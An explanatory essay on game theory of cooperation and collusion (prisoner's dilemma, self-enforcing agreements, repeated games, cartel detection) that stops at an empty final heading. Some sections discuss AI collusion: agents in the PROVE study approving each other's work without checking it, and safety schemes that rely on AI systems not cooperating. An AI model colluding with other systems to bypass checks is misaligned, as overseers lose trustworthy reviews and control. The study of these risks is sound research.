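# How long cooperation between self-interested agents lasts, and what breaks it

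## Self-interested agents, cooperation and collusion

Parties often help one another because each of them gains by it. Firms keep their prices high together, states promise to defend each other, and computer programs check each other's code. Such cooperation may break down when one party could gain more by cheating the others, or when the gain that brought them together runs out. Machiavelli addressed both cases in *The Prince*, arguing that a prudent ruler ought not to keep his word when keeping it would hurt him and his reasons for giving it have gone. The economist Telser (1987) quotes that passage at the start of *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, which analyzes agreements that no court enforces.

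Machiavelli conceded that his advice would be bad if all men were good. That leaves room for other kinds of bonds, such as the friendship between good people that Aristotle distinguished from friendships of utility, which rest on what each party gets from the other. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, mostly assume that people are self-interested and try to find out how much they will still cooperate.

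An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or a program. A self-interested agent acts to advance its own goals, whatever they are. According to *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, such an agent is motivated by its own description of the states of the world it likes, and it need not want to harm others or care only about things that benefit itself. Two charities that compete for the same donors are self-interested in this sense, even if nobody at either one keeps any of the money. Utility theory assigns a number to how much an agent likes each state, and these numbers are the payoffs of a game.

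An alliance is any arrangement, such as a cartel, coalition or treaty, in which agents keep helping one another towards something each wants. An agent cooperates when it does its part in the alliance, and defects when it breaks the arrangement for private gain while the others keep to it. The shared benefit is how much more each member gets with the alliance than without it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

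The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. Police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperation with the other robber, and confessing is defection.

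The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form of the game using four payoffs: T, the temptation, for defecting against a cooperator; R, the reward, for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment, for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker" payoff, for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. For example, the payoffs can be 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament between computer programs, which *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes. In each cell below, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

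| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A therefore does better to defect whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Defecting earns A more on average even if A is unsure what B will do. Let q be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating then earns A 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The advantage of defecting is 1 + q, which is positive for every q. Trusting B does not remove the temptation to defect, since the advantage rises from 1 when A is certain B will defect to 2 when A is certain B will cooperate. The argument requires each agent to know its own payoffs, but not the other's goals.

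Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both agents cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded their game as a counterexample to the idea that an equilibrium deserves to be called the solution of a game. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, answered in comments on their draft that the result did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. A long series of rounds is a different game, because each player can reward or punish the other for what they did in the previous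 round.

In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters. If the agents meet again, the sizes of the payoffs also matter. With the numbers above, R (3) is larger than the average of T and S (2.5), so two agents that took turns cheating each other would earn less than two that cooperated steadily.

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that rationally pursue their goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap, and each does better to keep it whatever the other does, yet both prefer the swap to no swap. Ordinary trade therefore contains the same problem, and markets work only where something overcomes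 or avoids it. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter in the AI Safety Book, extends the point to AI, arguing that making each system reliable on its own does not protect against bad results that the systems produce together.

### Self-enforcing arrangements and how they end

If both agents promise to cooperate but then choose in private, the payoffs stay the same and each still does better by defecting. In ordinary trade, courts often change the payoffs. A seller who takes the money and keeps the goods can expect a penalty large enough to reduce the payoff for defecting from 5 to below 3. But a cartel cannot ask a judge to enforce its price-fixing, states rarely have a court that can compel them to honour a military pact, and AI systems that collude against the people who run them can hardly ask those people to enforce the agreement. Such alliances have to be self-enforcing, meaning that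 the members' own incentives must sustain them.

In Telser's account, a self-enforcing agreement lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing the agreement than ending it. The parties judge for themselves whether someone has broken the terms. No third party assesses the damage or decides whether a breach was deliberate or accidental, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. A party considering cheating therefore weighs the gain against the future benefits it would lose if the other side found out and left.

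The earlier article *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) reduces this to one test: a party stops keeping to an agreement if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. (Present value is what future gains are worth today, with distant and doubtful ones counting for less.) In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, there are no future gains and the gain from defecting is at least 1, so cooperation fails the test. It can pass only if defecting would put future gains at risk. Keeping to an agreement can therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the whole relationship, even though mutual cooperation is never one in a single round.

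It follows that a self-enforcing alliance can end in more than one way, even though the test is always the same.

A member may cheat even while cooperation still benefits both. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a member that defects alone gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. A cartel firm does this when it secretly sells below the agreed price.

The shared benefit may also disappear, as when two states ally against a third and the third collapses. In the terms of the table, R has fallen from 3 to 1, so the members now get no more together than they would apart, even though neither has betrayed the other. If the alliance continues anyway, something other than the benefit must be sustaining it, perhaps habit or attachment.

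Finally, a member may get a better offer. The simple prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because players can't leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extended game, the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which either player may opt out, and both then receive a payoff O that lies between P and R. If O is 2, an agent that expects its partner to defect does best to leave, because mutual defection would yield only 1, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. While O stays below 3, an agent gains by leaving only if its partner would otherwise defect. But if one member's outside option (the best it can get by leaving) rises to 4 a round, that member has a reason to leave even though its partner has been faithful and the alliance still yields 3 a round.

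These differences matter because they call for different remedies. Punishment can deter a member who is tempted to cheat but still values the alliance. It is useless once the shared benefit has gone, because the only penalty in Telser's account is ending the agreement, and nobody fears losing an agreement that no longer benefits them. If a member gets a better offer, the others can match it or let that member leave. Because each party decides whether to stay based on what it believes about its prospects, an alliance can also break up over a breach that never took place, even though it would still benefit its members.

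### When cooperation counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. The payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma leaves out this harm because it lists only the players' payoffs. Two robbers who both keep silent are cooperating with each other, but the prosecutor loses his case. Two firms that stop undercutting each other are cooperating too, but their customers pay higher prices.

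Definitions of collusion vary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Collusion*, has nearly the same wording. Hammond and colleagues note that in its older use in law and economics, collusion generally means secretive cooperation at the expense of others, usually in breach of a law, a rule or an ethical standard. With the older meaning, one can look for secrecy without first asking whose wishes count, whereas calling cooperation "unwanted" requires saying who does not want it. For example, an AI monitor that reports another system's misconduct is cooperating with its operator, but that cooperation is unwelcome to the system it reports.

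Here, collusion means cooperation among some agents that breaks the rules set for them or harms those outside the group. Secrecy seems a poor basis for the definition because open agreements can also harm outsiders. Oil-exporting states, for example, have publicly announced their production quotas for decades, and the quotas raise the price motorists pay. Colluders often need secrecy, though, because outsiders who find out may try to stop them.

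By this definition, a cartel has no internal feature that distinguishes it from an honest partnership. The same expectations and threats can sustain either, so learning how to make cooperation last also teaches something about how to make collusion last. Outsiders may well want cooperation to fail. A competitive market depends on firms failing to cooperate over prices, and Hammond and colleagues observe that several methods for making AI systems safe, including some in which one system oversees another, depend on a similar failure.

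### AI systems as self-interested agents

An AI system can be self-interested, as the lecture slides use the term, without having feelings or wanting to survive. It needs only a goal and behaviour that tends towards it. The goal may come from training, as when a pricing algorithm adjusts itself towards whatever has earned more profit, or from a written instruction. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) runs experiments with agents built on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Each agent is instructed to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy", which gives it both a self-interested goal and a rule to follow. How steadily a language model pursues such a goal has to be tested. For simpler systems such as trading algorithms, Hammond and colleagues doubt that one can speak of an intent to collude.

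Pricing is the classic case of collusion. Around 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices from past prices, the weather and information about competitors. If two stations on the same road both charge a high price, both do well. If one undercuts the other, it takes the other's customers, but if both cut their prices, both earn little. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the motorists who pay these prices are not players. The worry is that the programs learn to keep prices high because it is profitable, even though no developer intended it and the programs never communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues think this distinction may not hold for AI systems, whose actions can be coordinated by a common cause as well as by messages.

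*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a second case, without a market, in which two language-model agents work side by side over a series of episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of what the other did. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the rule requires both agents to reject.

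The reward, however, encourages agents to accept work without checking it. It gives 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, whether or not anyone checked. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. In this setting the work is correct 87% of the time, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Two agents that respond to these rewards will approve each other's work without checking it, and Luo and colleagues stress that this requires no intent to deceive. Outsiders rely on the check and believe that somebody has read the log.

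The two cases look alike from outside, but their payoffs differ. A petrol station that undercuts its neighbour gains at the neighbour's expense. In the checking game, both agents get the sum of the points from the two verdicts, so an agent that goes back to rejecting lowers its own expected score along with its partner's. With p at 0.87, two acceptances are worth 17.4 points on average, one acceptance and one rejection 10, and two rejections 2.6. Accepting is better whatever the partner does, so mutual acceptance is a Nash equilibrium even in a single episode. Hammond and colleagues also allow for this kind of case, in which the agents' interests complement each other but conflict with everybody else's. Cheating by one member can end a price-fixing arrangement, but neither agent in the checking game gains by defecting. If only the payoffs sustain their cooperation, it should last until the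 reward ends or the work is wrong more often than right.

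## Repeated dealings and the effect of a known end

Telser's test compares the gain from cheating today with the later gains that cheating puts at risk, so its result depends on how much an agent cares about later rounds and how likely those rounds are. Game theorists combine both in the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and sees a one-in-nine chance that its market will disappear by then, has a δ of 0.8. If agents value later rounds as much as this one, δ is just the chance of another round, and they can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all, which is 2 when δ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

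### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose each agent cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Suppose also that each agent always sees what the other did, though members of real alliances often cannot.

An agent that faces a grim-trigger player and cooperates throughout earns R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it earns T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

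R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds when the later rounds together count for at least as much as the present one.

The threat is credible because carrying it out is in each agent's own interest. Once someone has defected, each agent expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect.

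The same kind of threat can sustain many other arrangements, including unfair ones. Suppose A defects in every third round and B keeps cooperating. Over three rounds, A collects 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 and B collects 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, or about 3.7 and 2 a round. Permanent mutual defection would give B only 1 a round, so a patient B will accept the arrangement if that is the alternative.

The general result is the folk theorem, by which any feasible set of payoffs can result from an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure if the others did all they could to hurt it. In their survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) credit the theorem to Friedman (1971) and to Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986).

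Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, so the theory rules out cooperation below the threshold but does not guarantee it above. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

### When the benefit shrinks

The threshold also shows that an alliance can break down while cooperation would still benefit its members. In a cartel whose product is slowly going out of use, for example, R might decline from 3 while δ stays at 0.8, T at 5 and P at 1. Cooperation then holds only while R ≥ 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. At R = 1.7, each member would still get more if both cooperated than if both defected, since 1.7 is more than 1. But neither can rely on the other to cooperate, because the immediate gain from defecting now exceeds the value of the future cooperation that would be lost.

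Rearranging the condition shows that cooperation lasts only while the shared benefit, R − P, is at least (1 − δ)(T − P). *Refundable Deposits* (2026) states this in rescaled payoffs: if mutual defection is worth 0 and defecting alone is worth 1, mutual cooperation must be worth at least 1 − δ. In the example, the benefit starts at 2, and cooperation fails when it drops below 0.8, or 40% of its starting value. More patient members would cooperate for longer, and at a δ of 0.95 they would continue until only a tenth of the benefit was left.

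The minimum of 1.8 applies when members expect R to stay the same. If every round brings a one-in-ten chance that the benefit disappears for good, the next round of cooperation counts for only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and R must be at least 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12. An alliance worth 2 a round to each member then breaks up, although it would survive if the members expected the benefit to last.

Once R is below 2.5, the members could in principle earn more by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. Taking turns brings each an average of 2.5 a round, and at a δ of 0.8 they are patient enough to sustain it. People seem to find this hard. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a 2014 experiment in which the payoffs changed partway through, so that steady cooperation could no longer be an equilibrium but taking turns still could. Cooperation dropped quickly, and players showed only some signs of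 taking turns.

High demand can also strain a cartel. If demand doubles for one round, and every payoff in that round doubles with it, undercutting the cartel gains 4 instead of 2, while the punishment still costs 2 in each later round. The δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so members with a δ of 0.6 would cooperate in ordinary rounds but be tempted to undercut during the boom. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that a cartel should respond by lowering its own prices when demand is high, which leaves less to gain by undercutting them. They find the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices consistent with this. A fall in cartel prices during a boom may therefore be a way to hold the cartel together rather than a sign that it has collapsed.

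### A known last round

In the examples so far, neither agent knew which round would be the last. If two agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in round 10 because there is no future to protect. In round 9, each knows that the other will defect in round 10 and that cooperating now cannot change that, so both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round back to the first. Each agent ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have earned.

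Cooperation breaks down because the agents know which round is last, not because the game is short. Agents who always have a 90% chance of another round also expect to play ten rounds on average, but they are never sure that a round is the last. Their δ of 0.9 is far above the threshold for sustaining cooperation.

A benefit that everyone knows will run out has the same effect as a known last round. Suppose R, each member's payoff from mutual cooperation, starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 a round, so that it first drops below 1.8 in round 14. If the members cannot take turns, no one will cooperate from round 14 on. A member who defects in round 13 therefore loses no later cooperation. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so no one cooperates even in round 1, when R is still 3. Such an alliance has a chance if its members are unsure when the benefit will run out.

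Backward induction is a strong argument with a rather fragile foundation, and there are two standard ways to escape it.

Benoît and Krishna (1985) showed that cooperation can survive a known end if the one-round game has several equilibria, some better for the players than others. Suppose the two agents in a prisoner's dilemma have a further option, a feud, in which each gets −2 and whoever stops fighting alone gets −3. The feud is an equilibrium, since neither gains by stopping first, and so is ordinary mutual defection, which gives each agent 1. In a two-round game, the agents can agree to cooperate in round 1 and play ordinary defection in round 2, unless somebody cheats, in which case they feud. An agent that cheats gains 2 in round 1 but loses 3 in round 2, because it gets −2 instead of 1. The plain prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the agents can't use the last round to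 punish cheating in this way.

The other way cooperation can survive a known end is for players to be unsure of their partner's strategy. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, proposed this to explain why people in experiments cooperate at all. Suppose A thinks that B either plays grim trigger or always defects. If B plays grim trigger, A gets 30 over ten rounds by also playing grim trigger and only 14 by defecting throughout. If B always defects, A gets 9 by playing grim trigger and 10 by defecting throughout. Playing grim trigger therefore either gains A 16 or loses A 1, so A does better on average by starting with cooperation if the chance that B plays grim trigger is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. With four rounds instead of ten, the chance must be above 1 in 5.

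A small doubt of this kind also changes how a purely self-interested B behaves. If B defects early, it reveals that it is self-interested and loses A's cooperation for the rest of the game, so B does better to act like a cooperator until near the end. Both may then cooperate for most of the game, even if both are self-interested. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the idea and showed that in a long enough finite game, the right small doubt can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, which brings back the old difficulty of predicting which outcome will occur.

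More recent theory offers other ways to sustain cooperation despite a known end. *Refundable Deposits* calculates that if the members put up deposits, two or three rounds are enough for cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas where it could last without a fixed end. Someone has to hold the money, though, so the arrangement is no longer quite self-enforcing. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) replaces the usual notion of equilibrium with one under which cooperation in all H rounds is stable exactly when (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With the standard payoffs, three rounds are enough. Cooperation is then stable even in the final round, when most people in practice stop cooperating.

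### How people play

Early experiments gave only weak support to the idea that people cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. Roth and Murnighan (1978) had each subject play one repeated game against a programmed opponent. The share of subjects who cooperated in the first round rose from 19% when the chance of another round was about 10% to only 36% when it was about 90%.

Later experimenters let people play many repeated games in a row, and the effect grew with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, and used it to estimate what practised players would have done with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

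| Chance of another round | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate at moderate rates regardless of how likely the game is to continue. With experience, they learn to defect when it will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably continue.

In these data, people cooperated more often when δ was above the threshold, but the threshold predicted cooperation poorly. In the opening round of the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and only 49% did where it was high enough. Economists often assume that firms will sustain a profitable collusive price if they can, and Dal Bó and Fréchette take the evidence to contradict that assumption.

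Part of the explanation is S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The threshold leaves it out because the derivation assumes that the partner will start by cooperating, and real players cannot be sure of that. If an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, then with the standard payoffs it should play grim trigger only if δ is at least 0.6. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when this condition is met. In the seventh game, 56% of people cooperated where the payoffs and δ met this stricter condition, and 16% did where they did not. Even so, some games that met it saw little cooperation, and rates were high only where cooperating was still the better choice for a player with serious doubts about the partner.

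The same doubt makes an alliance with a shrinking benefit end sooner. At a δ of 0.8, cooperation stops being risk-dominant when R drops below 2, though it remains an equilibrium until R drops below 1.8. If people behave as they do in the laboratory, many such alliances will fail while cooperation is still possible in theory.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested whether an uncertain end matters apart from the number of rounds. He compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length whose end everybody knew, and found more cooperation in the first round when the end was uncertain. By contrast, Lugovskyy and colleagues (2015) found that a random end did not raise contributions in public-goods games, where people decide how much to pay into a common pot. Contributions did, however, fall more steeply between the first round and the last when the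 end was fixed.

The fullest evidence on fixed endings comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018). Students at New York University played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a new random partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. In every game, each player earned 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 87 in the "difficult" version and left the partner with 5, compared with 63 and 22 in the "easy" version. The figures below show cooperation rates in games 1–15, then in games 16–30.

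| Version | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Backward induction correctly predicts play in the last round, but in the easy eight-round game it is badly wrong about the first. Players slowly learned something like it, starting with the last rounds. Most came to cooperate up to a chosen round and defect from then on. If a partner is going to defect in round 7, the best reply is to defect in round 6, and in the easy eight-round game the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated a thousand games. In these simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% in the easy eight-round version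 even after long experience, but it soon fell below 10% in the other three versions.

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because more rounds make cooperation worth more, while the most that a cautious cooperator can lose is still one bad round. The experiment by Embrey and colleagues is evidence against another explanation, that people cannot think back through so many steps. They chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same trust: a player needed to think it about 41% likely that the partner would play grim trigger. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, even though the eight-round game took twice as many steps of reasoning.

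The account of Kreps and his co-authors also has fairly direct support. Andreoni and Miller (1993) told some players that they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. They told others that the chance was 0.1%. The first group cooperated more, which is what we would expect if people cooperate partly because their partner might be a cooperator. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel report that what players said they expected their partners to do was generally accurate, and that players foresaw that behaviour would develop differently in games with a fixed end and games without one.

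### Language models in repeated games

Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, no doubt including grim trigger and backward induction, but they don't necessarily act on it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which models from Google and OpenAI played each other and ten classic strategies, with the standard payoffs. After each round, the match ended with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximize total score. The corresponding values of δ are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so a self-interested agent has reason to cooperate in the first two settings but not in the third.

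| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-1.5-flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| gpt-4o-mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

The newer Google model, gemini-2.5-flash, behaved much as the threshold implies, but OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini did not. The tournaments ran in phases, and after each phase high-scoring types multiplied and low-scoring ones died out. In the 75% tournament, gpt-4o-mini was extinct by the third phase, while gemini-2.5-flash went from 2 of the 24 places to 16 by the end. The 96% is a little less strange given that, at a 75% chance of ending, about three moves in four are opening moves, so the figure mostly reflects gpt-4o-mini's tendency to open by cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it went on, so small differences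 between the rates mean little, but the collapse to 2% is a large one.

In another tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, the two newer models and Anthropic's claude-3-haiku played only against one another, a random player and a program that tried to work out its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Agents inclined to cooperate with programs like themselves could also collude with them if the payoffs reward it.

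A longer future does not always bring more cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had language models play a repeated trust game at six values of δ between 0.70 and 0.95. For most of the models, payoffs peaked at 0.925, or about 13 expected rounds, and cooperation was near its highest there. Beyond that, longer games helped some models and hurt others. In theory, raising δ can only make cooperation easier to sustain, so the declines must come from how the models play, not from their incentives.

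*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examined models that could send each other messages and played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They were still cooperating 89% to 95% of the time at the end. An earlier version of the paper compared this with backward induction, as if the models were ignoring a known last round. The corrected version drops the comparison because backward induction requires players to know when the game will end.

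Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did announce the end. He tested 25 models in prisoner's dilemmas, public-goods games and similar games, most of them ten rounds long, and the models differed enormously:

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro began at 87%, stayed above 54% through round 9 and fell to exactly 0% in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to 0% in the last round.
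- Claude Opus 4.6 began at 99–100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. People typically manage 10–20%.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but he acknowledges that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. The drop to 57% is hard to interpret because the more advanced models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs, once in each setting, and some of those programs defect from the start. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5% of the time after a defection, so much of the decline may be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end.

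If Gemini 3 Pro behaved the same way in a collusive arrangement, telling it the date of the last round would probably end the collusion in that round but have much less effect on earlier rounds. Its reasoning took into account that no rounds followed round 10, but did not extend the argument back to round 9. An overseer who hoped that a fixed end date would unravel collusion from the start would be relying on this backward reasoning, which neither this model nor most of the students in New York used.

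## Detecting and punishing a member that cheats

Grim trigger deters cheating only if the other members notice the cheating and then carry out the threat. Both are assumed in the calculations so far. In a real cartel, each firm knows its own prices and sales, but its rivals can secretly offer discounts and deny it afterwards. If the others don't find out, or find out and do nothing, a cheat loses no future cooperation, so members' patience does not deter cheating.

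### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the few firms in an industry would like to collude and argued that they often fail because they have trouble policing the agreement. Enforcement mostly means finding out who is secretly undercutting the agreed price. Once the others know, they match the lower price and the cheat loses its advantage.

A discount is hard to hide if many customers get it. If a rival hears of any one discount with probability p, it hears of at least one of n discounts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even when p is only 1%, the probability is 63% for 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. A cheat therefore does best to offer discounts to a few large buyers. Stigler predicted that cartel members would often keep to the agreed price with small shops while undercutting one another for chain stores' business.

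A cartel can't rely on buyers to reveal which members are cheating. A buyer may mention one seller's discount to get another to match it, but it learns to keep quiet if the discount disappears each time it does so. It may also invent discounts to see how other sellers respond. Governments are an exception, because many of them open sealed bids in public and disclose each bidder's name and price. This protects taxpayers from corrupt officials, but it also helps colluding firms police each other, since they can see at once which member bid too low.

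Where prices stay hidden, members have to judge from sales whether another member is cheating. A secret discount is worth giving only if it wins customers, but customers also change suppliers for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player loses 20 of 50 rounds when the expected number is 15. If the chance of losing a round is 30%, a player using a fair die will lose at least 20 of 50 rounds about 8% of the time, at least 40 of 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 of 1,000 practically never. The player can eventually be sure of being cheated, but the cheat profits until then.

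Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rivals became suspicious. He assumed that a firm suspects a rival when the number of old customers the firm loses and the number of them the rival picks up are both more than one standard deviation (the typical size of a random fluctuation) above average. With two sellers and 20 buyers, a cheat can raise its sales by 6.9% without suspicion if 95% of buyers would normally stay with their supplier, and by 12.6% if only 80% would. With 400 buyers and the 95% rate, it can raise them by only 1.5%, because random fluctuations are relatively smaller in a large group. Stigler put the probability of both things happening by luck at about 10%, so firms would sometimes suspect an honest rival.

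A cartel that struggles to detect cheating can discourage it by setting a price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members gain little from undercutting. It can also fix each firm's market share and inspect everyone's output, or assign each buyer to one seller. Stigler thought these two methods more effective than policing prices, but they leave evidence that antitrust authorities can find.

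### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out a rule that colluding firms would have reason to follow when they cannot tell cheating from bad luck. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much or that customers bought less than usual. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all stop restricting output for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding.

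The prisoner's dilemma can show how long such a price war has to last. Suppose the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are averages, since actual earnings now vary with demand, and δ is 0.9. Suppose also that the price is low in 10% of rounds when both agents cooperate and in 60% when one defects. After a low price, both defect for k rounds.

Let G be how much more the arrangement is worth to each agent than permanent mutual defection. Cooperating earns 2 more than mutual defection in the current round. In the next round the arrangement continues with probability 0.9, and otherwise a war postpones it by k rounds:

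G = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9G + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏG).

With k = 4, G is 15.3, and each agent loses (1 − 0.9⁴)G, or 5.25, in a war. An agent that defects gains 2 at once but raises the chance of a war by 50 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.25 = 2.36, so cooperating is better. With k = 3, the expected loss is only 1.96, so defecting is better.

If each agent could always see what the other did, the threat of two rounds of punishment would be enough to deter cheating, and neither would ever have to carry it out. With the noisy price, the agents spend about 4 of every 14 rounds punishing each other, and each earns an average of 2.43 a round instead of 3. More noise can make cooperation impossible. If weak demand alone caused a low price in 25% of rounds, even permanent punishment would fail to deter cheating, because false alarms would end cooperation so soon that a cheater would have too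 little to lose.

In this equilibrium, nobody cheats. Each member can work out that the others have no reason to, so everyone knows that a low price came from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because each does best to defect when the others do. If they let a low price pass, cheating would go unpunished and they could no longer trust one another. Green and Porter note that a cartel may choose to earn less in normal periods than a monopolist would, because this reduces the gain from cheating and so allows rarer or shorter wars.

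If Green and Porter are right, repeated price wars may keep a cartel together, so an outsider who sees prices collapse cannot infer that collusion has ended. Economists had usually read such wars as a sign that firms were trying to form a cartel and failing, and some concluded that regulators could leave those industries alone. Green and Porter's model requires rather special conditions: a stable industry, one imperfect sign of cheating that every firm can see, and no way to punish one suspect without hurting the rest.

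### A railway cartel and a sugar cartel

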